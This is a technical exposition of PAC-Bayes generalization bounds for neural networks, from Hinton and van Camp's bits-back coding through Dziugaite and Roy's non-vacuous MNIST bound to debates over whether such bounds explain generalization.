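In the 1990s, researchers used quantities similar to the KL term to keep networks from overfitting. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagine a sender who knows the training inputs and labels and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a trained network and corrections for its errors so the receiver can reconstruct the labels. The best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

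The simplest scheme rounds all weights to the same fine precision, which Hinton and van Camp call "a terrible waste of bits" because many weights can be very imprecise without affecting the predictions. Their alternative, which allows noisy weights, has four steps:

1. The sender and the receiver agree on P in advance. The sender trains the network and obtains Q, a normal distribution for each weight.
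2. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value from Q for each weight, rounded to a tiny tolerance t. The sender transmits this value using a code based on P, which takes −ln t − ln P(x) nats for the value x.
3. The sender transmits the corrections, and the receiver reconstructs the labels.
4. The receiver now has all the training data, runs the same learning algorithm and obtains the same Q. From Q and the transmitted value, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used. These amount to −ln t − ln Q(x) nats, which the receiver gets for free.

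Subtracting the random bits from the message length cancels the tolerance t and leaves ln Q(x) − ln P(x), whose average over Q is the KL divergence. Wallace introduced this "bits-back" scheme in 1990, according to *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004).

Consider the earlier weight, whose standard deviation under Q is 1% of the prior's and whose mean has moved by one prior standard deviation. Let t be a millionth of the prior's standard deviation. Sending the weight's precise value then takes 15.2 nats on average, and the receiver recovers 10.6. The difference is 4.6 nats, as in the formula. For a weight with the same distribution under Q and P, the receiver recovers everything, so the net message length is zero.

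Hinton and van Camp conclude that a network generalizes well if its weights contain much less information than the training labels do. The PAC-Bayes theorem turns this into a guarantee. If Q has zero training error on m examples, the bound on its error is 1 − e^(−K), where K = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/m. This is below 50% exactly when KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) is below m·ln 2. For 55,000 images in two equally common classes, m·ln 2 is about 38,100 nats, which is also the information in the labels (55,000 bits). So, apart from about 9 nats for the logarithmic term, the bound beats random guessing exactly when the weights take fewer nats to send than the labels. A KL divergence of 5,070 nats is 13% of the labels' 38,100.

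#### Flat minima

A flat minimum is a solution whose weights can be perturbed substantially with little increase in training error. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) connected flatness to code length in *Flat Minima*. A flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe than a sharp one because its weights can be specified less precisely.

They drew a box around the trained weights in which the network's outputs hardly change. If the box extends a distance Δ on either side of a weight, the weight adds −log Δ to the description length. This matches the term −½·ln(s/λ) in the Gaussian formula, where Δ corresponds to the noise's standard deviation. Their description length has no penalty for distance from the prior's mean because they do not assume a normal prior on the weights.

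Their training algorithm minimizes training error and this description length together. In one experiment, networks learned to classify noisy points in a plane from 200 examples. The best possible classifier errs on 9.27% of points. Ten ordinary networks had error rates 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above this optimum, while ten trained with the new algorithm were at most 0.25 points above it. The networks had only 20 hidden units.

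Fan and colleagues found that networks in flatter minima can generalize worse. They trained networks on different fractions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other datasets, then compared the volumes of their minima on a small part of the training data that all the networks fitted. The networks trained on only this small part had the largest volumes, and so the flattest minima, but by far the worst test accuracy.

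This result does not contradict the PAC-Bayes theorem, which only gives an upper bound on risk. When the KL divergence is large, the small dataset is not enough to guarantee that the network has low risk, but its risk may still be low. The result does show that the network with the lowest bound need not have the lowest risk.

With more data, the volumes almost always shrank, but those of the badly generalizing networks shrank faster. For several image datasets, the volume fell roughly as a power of m, the number of training examples. If P(A) fell in the same way, −ln P(A) would grow only in proportion to ln m, while the bound divides it by m.

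#### The marginal likelihood

The total message in the bits-back scheme consists of the weights and the corrections. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, showed that minimizing this total gives a standard quantity in Bayesian statistics. Suppose the network outputs probabilities for the labels and its loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is −ln of the probability that it gives to the correct label. If we apply the formula for the Gibbs posterior from the previous section with Catoni's parameter equal to m, every Q satisfies

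m·R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P) ≥ −ln Z,

where R̂(Q) is now the average loss on the training examples. Z is the probability that a network gives to all the training labels together, averaged over networks drawn from P. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood and use it to compare models. Equality holds if Q is the Bayesian posterior.

For example, if the losses on 55,000 images add up to 1,500 nats and the KL divergence is 5,000 nats, then Z is at least e^(−6500). This bound is equivalent to giving each correct label a probability of 89%, while random guessing gives 50%.

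Bayesian statisticians often say that the marginal likelihood has a built-in Occam's razor, meaning that it favors simple models. Germain and colleagues offer another explanation for this preference: maximizing the marginal likelihood also minimizes a PAC-Bayes bound on the expected loss. The negative log-likelihood generally has no upper limit, so they also proved versions of the bound for some unbounded losses.

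Other PAC-Bayes bounds can rank models differently from the marginal likelihood. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) notes that the KL divergence appears directly in the log marginal likelihood but under a square root in McAllester's bound. Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.10 and a KL divergence of 0.02 nats per example, and another has a loss of 0.02 and a KL divergence of 0.08. The second model has the better marginal likelihood, with a total of 0.10 against 0.12, but the first has the better square-root bound, at about 0.20 against 0.22.

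### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues argued that most definitions of flatness cannot explain generalization, because one can change a network's flatness without changing its predictions.

Their argument uses the fact that multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, since max(0, αx) = α·max(0, x). If we multiply all the weights going into a hidden layer by α and divide all the weights coming out of it by α, the network computes the same function and so has the same risk.

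Rescaling does change the flatness. Curvature measures how quickly the training loss rises away from the minimum. If α = 0.1, the incoming weights become ten times smaller, so a perturbation of a given size has ten times the effect, and the curvature in their directions becomes 100 times as large. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with nonzero curvature has an equivalent copy that is arbitrarily sharp. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many directions sharp at once.

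"Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets" proves that, for a network with one hidden layer, the connected region of nearly constant loss around every minimum has infinite volume, because the region extends through all the rescaled copies of that minimum. Every minimum is therefore equally flat when flatness is measured by volume.

A Gaussian prior P solves the problem of infinite volume because it gives every region a probability of at most 1. This is one reason Scherlis and Belrose measured regions by their probability under the initial distribution. But rescaling the trained network can still change the KL divergence. The divergence would stay the same if we rescaled P and Q together, but P is fixed in advance, so only Q changes.

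Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one hidden unit and two weights, w2·max(0, w1·x). Suppose both weights have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under P, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 under Q. The KL divergence is then 4.6 nats. Multiplying w1 by 10 and dividing w2 by 10 under Q raises it to 54 nats. A factor of 100 raises it to about 5,050 nats, as much as for the whole MNIST network in our earlier example. The stochastic network makes exactly the same predictions in all three cases.

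### Choosing the cheapest copy

The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for all Q at once, so we can use whichever rescaled copy of Q has the smallest KL divergence. Dinh and colleagues' objection shows that a bound computed from an arbitrary copy may be looser than necessary, but the bound is still valid.

Rouchouse and colleagues showed how to find the rescaled copy of a network with the smallest KL divergence. Each hidden unit has its own factor that multiplies its incoming weights and divides its outgoing ones. For a normal prior centered at zero, the KL divergence is a strictly convex function of the logarithms of these factors, so it has a single minimum. Their algorithm updates one unit's factor at a time with an explicit formula, and they proved that it converges to this minimum.

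Rescaling a hidden unit's weights can reduce the KL term. Suppose a unit has 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, each with standard deviation 1 under P and 0.03 under Q, the values used for MNIST. The noise terms add about 3.0 nats per weight, or 2,390 nats for the unit. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 raises the incoming weights' standard deviation under Q to 0.3, closer to the prior's. This reduces the KL term by 2.3 nats for each of the 784 incoming weights and increases it by the same amount for each of the 10 outgoing weights. If the squares of the incoming weights originally add up to 1, moving them farther from zero adds about 50 nats. The unit's total falls to about 690 nats.

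Rouchouse and colleagues tested the algorithm on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million. The KL divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its previous value and the bound to about half, as expected from a bound that depends on the square root of the KL divergence. Some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous.

However, this gain is too small for the largest MNIST network, whose noise terms alone contribute about 4.5 million nats to the KL term before rescaling. A quarter of that is still 20 nats per training image. The gain may also be smaller if Q has a separately optimized noise level for each weight, because the optimization can already move some weights closer to their prior distribution.

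In principle, one could remove the effect of rescaling entirely by describing a network with the products of the weights along each path from an input to an output. Rescaling leaves these products unchanged, and together with the signs of the weights they determine the function. Rouchouse and colleagues proved that the PAC-Bayes theorem also holds with the KL divergence between the distributions of these products and signs. This divergence is never larger than the one after the best rescaling, because merging equivalent networks can only make two distributions harder to tell apart. But nobody can compute it for realistic networks, because products of normal variables are not normal and paths that share weights are not independent.

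Reordering the hidden units also leaves the function unchanged. Dziugaite and Roy proved that accounting for a finite set of such symmetries lowers the KL divergence by at most the logarithm of their number, provided that P has the same symmetries. A layer of 600 units has 600! orderings, so the reduction is at most ln(600!), or about 3,240 nats. Achieving this reduction would require working with a mixture of 600! normal distributions, which is impractical. Dziugaite and Roy instead centered P on the network's random starting weights, assuming that training rarely undoes the ordering these weights establish. This gave them much better bounds than a prior centered at zero.

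## How was the first useful bound for an overparametrized network computed?

Nobody can compute the Gibbs posterior of a neural network, so researchers look for a good Q among normal distributions centered near the trained weights. This first worked for very small networks, and 15 years later for large ones.

### Testing one weight at a time

In 2002, Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units. The title refers to the fact that their bound covers a distribution over networks, not the trained network itself. They built this distribution in four steps:

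1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. For each weight in turn, hold the others fixed and find how much normal noise the weight can take before the training error rises by a set amount, such as 5 percentage points.
3. Add noise to all the weights at once. The training error now usually rises too much, so multiply all the variances by a common factor until the rise is back to the set amount.
4. Estimate the training error of this stochastic network by sampling, and put it into the PAC-Bayes bound together with the KL divergence.

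Their P was a normal distribution centered at zero with the same variance for every weight.

One test problem was artificial, with 100 training examples and 25 inputs, only one of which carried any information about the label. The other used 200 examples from ADULT, a set of census records. In these experiments, the best earlier bound for a single network was around 100, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bounds for the stochastic networks were two to three orders of magnitude lower and stayed below 1. The noise also raised the error less than expected. On the census data, it added one percentage point to the training error but only about half a point to the test error.

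Langford and Caruana also looked at whether the bound could show when to stop training. The bound was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both problems. The true error was lowest after about 6,000 on the artificial problem and 18,000 on the census data, so the bound was only a rough guide.

These networks were not overparametrized. A network with 25 inputs and two hidden units has about 55 weights, roughly half the number of training examples in the artificial problem.

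The method fails for much larger networks because of step 2. Dziugaite and Roy point out that a single weight in a massively overparametrized network often has a negligible effect on the training error. Almost every weight can then tolerate a lot of noise when the others stay fixed, so the test doesn't identify which weights matter when all of them are noisy. The common factor in step 3 doesn't help, because it shrinks the noise on important and unimportant weights alike.

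### Minimizing the bound directly

Dziugaite and Roy used gradient descent to minimize the bound itself, adjusting all the means and variances of Q together instead of testing weights one by one. They first trained ordinary networks on the two-class version of MNIST, with 55,000 images. They drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.04, cut off at ±0.08, and ran stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 20 passes through the data.

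P is a normal distribution centered on the starting weights w0, with the same variance λ for every weight. The theorem allows this because the starting weights are random numbers that do not depend on the images.

No single λ suits every network, so they chose it after training from the grid λ = 0.1·e^(−j/100), for j = 1, 2, 3, …. Neighboring values differ by about 1%. The jth value gets a fraction 6/(π²j²) of the failure probability δ = 0.025. These fractions add up to 1, so by the union bound, all the resulting bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Choosing the jth value adds ln(π²j²/6) nats to the numerator of the bound. The search starts at λ = e^(−6), or about 0.0025, which corresponds to j = 370 and adds about 12 nats.

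The search for Q starts with its means at the trained weights and minimizes

(average surrogate loss of Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + 2·ln j + ln(π²m/(6δ))) / (2(m − 1)) ).

This objective differs from the bound they finally report in two ways, both of which make gradient descent possible. First, it replaces the training error with the logistic loss, a smooth function that is never smaller than the error. The training error is a count, which a tiny change in the weights usually leaves unchanged, so its gradient is zero. Second, it uses the square-root form of the theorem, which keeps decreasing as the KL divergence falls. When the KL divergence is large, the exact bound stays near 100% and its gradient is almost zero.

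Each step of the search draws one random network from Q by adding fresh noise to the means. It computes this network's loss on the training images and adjusts the means, the variances and λ to reduce the objective. The search treats λ as continuous and rounds it to a neighboring grid value at the end. It took 200,000 steps, each using the whole training set, so it made 10,000 times as many passes through the data as the original training.

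None of these shortcuts can invalidate the bound, because the theorem holds for every Q at once. Dziugaite and Roy also tried an objective without the square root, which is closer to the exact bound when training error is low, and got similar results.

### From the search result to a number

The training error of Q is an average over infinitely many networks, so Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 networks from Q and measured their average training error. The true average could be slightly higher. With probability at least 1 − δ′, where δ′ = 0.01, the kl between the measured and the true average is at most ln(2/δ′)/150,000. Allowing for this gap adds only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to the measured error.

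The last step inverts the kl. For the network with 600 hidden units, the upper limit on Q's training error is 2.8%, and the KL divergence is 5,144 nats. The confidence level and the grid add about 27 nats if λ ended near its starting value. The right-hand side of the theorem is therefore 5,171/54,999 ≈ 0.0940. We need the p for which kl(0.028‖p) equals this number. At p = 0.161,

0.028·ln(0.028/0.161) + 0.972·ln(0.972/0.839) ≈ −0.0490 + 0.1430 = 0.0940.

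The bound is 16.1%, as Dziugaite and Roy report. The square-root form would have given 24.5%. With the same KL divergence and no training errors, the exact bound would have been 9.0%, so the 2.8% of errors that the noise introduces account for about 7 of the 16 percentage points.

### Why the prior is centered on the starting weights

If P were centered at zero instead, the KL divergence would include the squared distance of the trained weights from zero. Much of that distance comes from the random initial weights, which don't depend on the data.

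A rough calculation shows how much the center of P matters. Suppose training did not move the weights, and Q adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each of the 471,000 weights. If P is centered on the starting weights and has the same noise level, the KL divergence is zero. If P is centered at zero, the KL divergence is about 95,000 nats, even with the best choice of λ. That is about 1.7 nats per training image, which gives an error bound of 82% for a network with no training errors, higher than the error rate of random guessing.

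Dziugaite and Roy gave a symmetry argument for centering P at the starting weights, which is that training rarely undoes the ordering of the hidden units in those weights. *Revisiting Generalization for Deep Learning* (Dziugaite, 2018) describes the same idea geometrically. If training does not completely change the direction of the weights from zero, the starting weights are a better center for P than zero.

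Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, tested how much each ingredient contributes. He trained networks with two hidden layers on 50,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, using the original ten classes or merging them into five or two. He kept the center of Q at the trained weights and compared three setups:

- With P centered at zero and the same noise on every weight, the bounds on MNIST were much worse than in the other two setups.
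- With P centered on the starting weights and the same noise on every weight, the bounds on MNIST became non-vacuous.
- With P centered on the starting weights and a separately optimized noise level for each weight, the bounds were about the same as with equal noise.

On CIFAR-10, all the bounds were vacuous.

The third result is surprising, because the noise levels were supposed to adapt to how sensitive each weight is. This is partly because the optimization did not find the best levels. When Pitas calculated them from a formula that assumes the loss rises quadratically around the trained weights, the MNIST bounds improved by 5–10%. He also calculated the best prior variances from the training data. This is not valid under the theorem, but it shows how much a better prior variance could help. The bounds improved by another 5–10% but were still far from tight. He concluded that Q needs correlated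 noise, because independent noise on each weight is too restrictive.

His comparison does not cover the 2017 method's shift of the means of Q away from the trained weights. Dziugaite and Roy say this shift was necessary to get bounds as tight as theirs. In 2002, Langford and Caruana had suggested shifting the weights as a possible improvement.

### The bounds

The table shows Dziugaite and Roy's results for six networks trained on real labels and one trained on random labels. Errors and bounds are in percent. The errors of the stochastic networks are upper limits that allow for sampling error.

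| Hidden layers | Weights | Trained network: training error | Trained network: test error | Stochastic network: training error | Stochastic network: test error | KL divergence (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 5,144 | 16.1 |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 5,977 | 17.9 |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 5,791 | 17.0 |
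| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6,534 | 18.6 |
| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 8,558 | 22.3 |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 7,861 | 20.1 |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.7 | 50.8 | 11.2 | 50.3 | 201,131 | 135.2 |

All six bounds for real labels are far below the 50% error of random guessing, but they are five to six times the stochastic networks' error on test images. A test-set bound for the same networks would be close to 3%.

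The KL divergence grows slowly with the size of the network. From the smallest to the largest network with two hidden layers, the number of weights grows by a factor of 7.3 and the KL divergence by a factor of 1.5. In the largest network, the KL divergence is only 0.0036 nats per weight. By comparison, upper bounds on the VC dimension of these networks range from 26 million to 187 million.

The bounds still rise with network size, but the test errors do not. The network with three hidden layers has the lowest test error, both with and without noise, but the second-highest bound. Choosing the network with the lowest bound would have meant choosing one of the two with the highest test error. Dziugaite and Roy suspect that the bounds rise partly because their KL divergence ignores symmetries, and larger networks have more of them.

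### What the bound guarantees

The first row of the table means that if the 55,000 training images come independently from one distribution, then with probability at least 96.5%, the stochastic network errs on at most 16.1% of new images from that distribution. The remaining 3.5% allows 2.5% for a failure of the PAC-Bayes theorem with its grid and 1% for a failure of the estimate of the training error.

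The bound limits the average risk of networks drawn from Q and only weakly constrains the risk of any one of them. By Markov's inequality, at most half of the networks drawn from Q can have a risk above 32.2%. The bound does not limit the risk of the network that SGD produced, and the noise roughly doubles the test error. In the talk slides *Deep Neural Networks*, Roy and Džiugaitė (2017) state that the bounds strictly concern "a random perturbation of the SGD solution". Applying them to the SGD solution itself takes further arguments.

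Even this description is slightly generous, because the search also moved the center of Q. To measure how far, Dziugaite and Roy took the difference between each weight's trained value and its mean under Q, divided it by the weight's standard deviation under Q, and summed the squares over all the weights. They did the same for 10,000 networks drawn from Q. With real labels, the trained network was closer to the center than all 10,000, and they concluded that it lies well inside the region that Q covers.

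This test is easy to pass with so many weights. The squared distance of a random draw is a sum of 471,000 independent terms that average 1, so it nearly always lies within 1% of 471,000. Pitas describes the draws as lying in a thin "bubble" around the center. A network that differs from the center by 0.9 standard deviations in every weight would be closer than practically any draw. Passing the test therefore shows that SGD's solution is no farther from the center than a typical noisy network, but it could still be almost as far.

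### Random labels

The network trained on random labels fits them with 0.7% error, but the search found no useful bound for it. The KL divergence is 201,131 nats, or 3.7 per image, which is more than five times the information in the labels. The 1.352 that Dziugaite and Roy report (135.2% in the table) is the square-root term alone and leaves out the training error. Inverting the kl instead gives a bound of about 99%, which is also not useful for a problem with two classes.

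The search also moved the center of Q considerably away from the trained weights, unlike with real labels, and the training error rose to 11.2%. Dziugaite notes that the ideal outcome would have been Q equal to P. This Q ignores the data and misclassifies about half of the training images, but its KL divergence is zero, so its bound would be just under 52%. The search started at a network that had memorized the labels and never reached this Q. Its result is therefore not the lowest bound that the theorem allows for random labels, and the gap between 5,144 and 201,131 nats partly reflects where the search stopped. No search could have brought a valid bound well below 50%, however, because every network misclassifies half of new images when their labels are random.

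## Why was such a bound taken to explain generalization?

Dziugaite and Roy's guarantee of at most 16% error is weak next to the roughly 3% that held-out images give. It attracted attention because it seemed to supply a reason why the network predicts well. The argument for this reading has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The bound is a theorem. With high probability, a stochastic network with low training error and a small KL divergence has low risk.
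2. Anyone can compute both quantities from the network and its training data.
3. The KL divergence is small where the network generalizes and large where it does not. It was about 39 times as large with random labels as with real ones.
4. It hardly grows with the size of the network.
5. A small KL divergence means that the solution is simple, in a sense that researchers had linked to generalization since the 1990s. The solution is flat and has a short description.
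6. Therefore, the network generalizes because training finds a simple solution.

No earlier result supported all five premises. VC bounds are theorems, but they have the same value for real and random labels. Work on flat minima and description length used the idea of simplicity, but Dziugaite and Roy point out that Hinton and van Camp never computed a bound to check whether short descriptions suffice to explain generalization.

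The five premises still don't establish the conclusion, which is about why the network generalizes. All five could be true of a network that generalizes for some other reason.

### What Dziugaite and Roy claimed

The 2017 paper makes a weaker claim than this argument. Its abstract says that "in order to explain generalization, we need nonvacuous bounds", which makes a nonvacuous bound a necessary condition for an explanation, not a sufficient one. The paper was criticizing vacuous norm-based bounds. A bound that allows 100% error is compatible with a network that has learned nothing, so it cannot explain why the network predicts well.

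Dziugaite and Roy write that their bounds "cannot entirely explain the magnitude of generalization" but can demonstrate that some generalization must occur. Their working hypothesis was that SGD can reach a good solution only when almost equally good ones fill a fairly large volume around it. They found such volumes in experiments with fully connected networks on one two-class problem.

They left open whether SGD must end up in such regions, and suspected that it does so only under certain conditions, perhaps including almost noise-free labels. They raised the possibility that the same structure explains SGD's success in practice, but called this a more ambitious question. Their conclusion lists "the hard work of understanding the generalization properties of SGD" as still to be done.

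### Wilson's defense

Wilson makes the strongest current case that such a bound explains generalization, starting from the difference between forbidding solutions and disfavoring them. People fitting a curve to a few points are usually advised to use a polynomial of low degree, which forbids complicated curves. Wilson instead allows a degree as high as 150 and adds a penalty that grows with the power of x, such as γ^j·w_j² for the coefficient w_j of x^j, with γ above 1. If γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it multiplies x and 1,024 when it multiplies x^10.

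Suppose a high-degree polynomial is fitted with a penalty on its high powers. If the points lie on a straight line, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty is nearly that line. If the points are pure noise, the polynomial uses its high powers to fit the noise. The model can therefore fit anything and still predict well when the data have a simple structure, a combination that Zhang and colleagues found puzzling in neural networks. Wilson calls the preference created by such a penalty a soft inductive bias. In simulations with three target functions, a penalized polynomial of degree 15 predicted as well as or better than ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and 15 at every training set size.

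The VC dimension does not reflect this preference, because the penalty does not exclude any polynomial. A PAC-Bayes bound can reflect it through P, which may give most of its probability to curves with small high-order coefficients. The KL divergence is then small for a curve that fits structured data and large for a curve that fits noise. This is why Wilson holds that PAC-Bayes bounds clearly pass Zhang and colleagues' randomization test.

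Wilson also argues that the behavior is not special to neural networks. A Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that allows exact calculations, can fit every CIFAR-10 training label even when some have been altered. As the share of altered labels grows, its test error rises steadily and its marginal likelihood falls, which corresponds to a weaker PAC-Bayes bound.

Wilson argues that adding weights makes a network more flexible and also strengthens its bias toward simple solutions. A larger network has more solutions that overfit, but the volume of flat solutions grows even more, so training is more likely to end in a flat one. The evidence includes measurements of effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. In a family of networks trained on CIFAR-100, this number rose with width until the networks could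 fit the training data, then fell as width increased further. Larger networks can also be easier to compress after training.

Wilson describes why larger models prefer simpler solutions as an open question, and says that researchers are at an early stage of understanding how scale affects this preference. The paper therefore leaves part of the conclusion unexplained, namely why training finds simple solutions.

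### Why a certificate is not an explanation

The test-set bound also satisfies most of the premises, yet nobody thinks it explains why the networks predict well. It is a theorem, anyone with held-out images can compute it, and it passes the randomization test. Unlike the PAC-Bayes bound, it does not rise as the networks grow.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) write that a validation set measures generalization after the fact and gives little insight into why an algorithm generalizes. They expect a generalization bound to work like a scientific theory and predict how learning algorithms behave under a wide range of conditions.

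*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020), co-written by Dziugaite and Roy, who published the 2017 bound, places explanations between two extremes. At one extreme, a VC bound depends on little more than the architecture and the number of examples, and its predictions are wrong. At the other, a test-set bound is precise but depends on every detail of the learned weights and the data. A satisfactory theory has to give up some precision to depend on fewer irrelevant details.

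By this standard, the 2017 bound is closer to the test-set bound than its link to simplicity suggests. It depends on a mean and a variance for every weight and holds for one stochastic network. Getting a bound for a wider network requires training that network and repeating the search.

Dziugaite and colleagues also show that the right explanation depends on what we vary. A support vector machine separates two classes of points with the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin to the nearest points. If the number of training examples m is much larger than the number of input dimensions p, the VC bound of order p/m is enough to explain the machine's low error, and the margin is irrelevant. If we keep adding dimensions and the machine still predicts well, the VC bound can't explain this, but a bound based on the margin can.

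One version of the margin bound is proportional to the length of the learned weight vector. But multiplying all the weights by 10 makes this bound ten times as large without changing any predictions. The length of the weight vector depends on how the data and the training method interacted, so it can correlate with the risk of machines trained in the usual way without being a cause of it. The same could be true of the KL divergence, which also changes when a network's weights are rescaled.

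### Simplicity and Occam's razor

Unlike the test-set bound, the PAC-Bayes argument appeals to simplicity. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2023) examines how learning theory can support Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simple hypotheses. He argues that a simpler class of predictors, meaning one with a lower VC dimension, is better because it comes with better guarantees. They ensure only that the chosen predictor is nearly as good as the best one in the class, which may still be bad, so one needs prior knowledge to decide how far to simplify.

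Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel also called *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, extends the argument to methods that trade off fit against simplicity. Someone who wants the training error to be a good indication of the risk has to give some preference to simple classes. This gives them a reason to adopt such a method, even if they don't assume that the truth is simple.

PAC-Bayes explanations of generalization also combine a theorem with empirical claims. The theorem gives a reason to trust a low training error when the KL divergence is small, but it does not guarantee that a solution with both properties exists. Experiments found one for handwritten digits, but this is an empirical fact about digits and networks. Wilson accounts for such solutions with another empirical claim, that both neural networks and real-world data tend toward patterns that a short computer program can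 produce. Sterkenburg regards the puzzle of generalization in neural networks as a modern form of the philosophical question of why induction is reliable.

In a PAC-Bayes bound, a solution is simple only relative to the prior P. The same Q can be simple relative to a prior centered on the starting weights and complex relative to one centered at zero. Wilson's preferred measure, the length of the shortest program that produces the predictor, depends less on this kind of choice, because changing the programming language changes the length by at most the size of a program that translates between the two languages.

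Wilson considers this difference negligible, since such a translator takes up kilobytes at most and datasets can take up terabytes. But one kilobyte is about 5,500 nats, more than the KL divergence in the 16.1% bound, so with 55,000 images the choice of language can decide whether a solution counts as simple.

Sterkenburg also warns that the 96.5% confidence of the 2017 bound is not the probability that this particular stochastic network has a risk below 16.1%. Drawing a conclusion about the network requires a further step, such as reasoning that either its risk is below 16.1% or an event with a probability of at most 3.5% has occurred.

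### The size of the gap

The stochastic version of the smallest network with one hidden layer misclassifies about 2.8% of training images and 3.4% of test images, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. The 2017 bound allows a gap of 13.3 points, so it explains why the gap is not 20 points but not why it is below 1.

For the bound to match the measured error, the KL divergence would have to be about 20 nats. The kl between 2.8% and 3.4% is about 0.00058, which gives 32 nats when multiplied by 55,000, and subtracting the confidence term leaves about 20. The measured KL divergence is about 250 times as large. If Q is P restricted to a set of good networks, a KL divergence of 20 nats means that about one in 500 million networks drawn from P would have to classify digits this well.

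Gastpar and colleagues proved that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. They consider estimates of the risk that use only the training set and the learned predictor, and that are meant to be accurate for every training algorithm and every source of data. If the class of predictors has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, every such estimate is off by at least about 1/8 for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and data source that they consider.

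A simplified version of the argument uses d equally likely points that the class shatters. The training set contains at most half of them. Suppose training produces a predictor with no training errors. In one case, the true labels agree with the predictor everywhere, so its risk is zero. In another, the labels of the unseen points are coin tosses, so the predictor errs on about half of those points and its risk is at least about 1/4. The training set and the predictor are the same in both cases, so any estimate based on them is off by at least about 1/8 in at least one case.

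The MNIST networks are in this range, since their VC dimension is typically at least their number of weights. Gastpar and colleagues count flatness-based PAC-Bayes measures among the affected estimates, but acknowledge that other researchers classify them differently. They conclude that a bound can be uniformly tight for overparametrized models only if it includes suitable assumptions about the data or the training algorithm. In a PAC-Bayes bound, such assumptions can enter through P.

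### Which changes to a network help?

If networks generalize because their KL divergence is small, the KL divergence should also predict which changes to a network or its training will reduce the gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures in this way. They varied batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width, with three values for each, which gave 3^7 = 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They stopped training each network at the same low training loss, because otherwise the loss itself would have predicted the gap. Repetitions and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

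They scored each measure by rank correlation. A pair of networks scores +1 if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller one, and the correlation is the average over all pairs. A correlation of 0.48 means the measure ranks about 74% of pairs correctly.

This score can be misleading. A measure that reflects only network depth and is otherwise random would reach 0.36, because depth had a strong effect on the generalization gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differ in only one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth-only measure gets an averaged score of 0.11.

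The table shows some of the results. The last three columns give the correlation when only the named setting changes. For comparison, the final row shows the score of the true gap after adding random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

| Measure | All pairs | Controlled average | Depth only | Width only | Dropout only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
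| Bound based on how far each layer can stretch its input | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.76 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.17 | −0.83 |
| Path norm (from products of weights along paths) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| PAC-Bayes, random perturbation | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| Sharpness, worst perturbation | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.19 | −0.36 |
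| Sharpness, worst perturbation scaled to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

Sharpness and PAC-Bayes measures did best overall, and Jiang and colleagues called them promising candidates for further research. The detailed results give less support to the view that such bounds explain generalization. The PAC-Bayes measure in the table is no better than chance when only width or dropout changes. The sharpness bound is always looser than the PAC-Bayes bound but ranks networks better, so a tighter bound does not necessarily rank networks more accurately by how well they generalize. The best measure in the table keeps only the size of the tolerable perturbation and drops the other terms, so it is not a bound.

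Networks that had moved farther from their starting weights tended to have smaller generalization gaps. This fits poorly with the 2017 bound, whose KL term increases with the square of this distance, although a different noise level could offset the increase.

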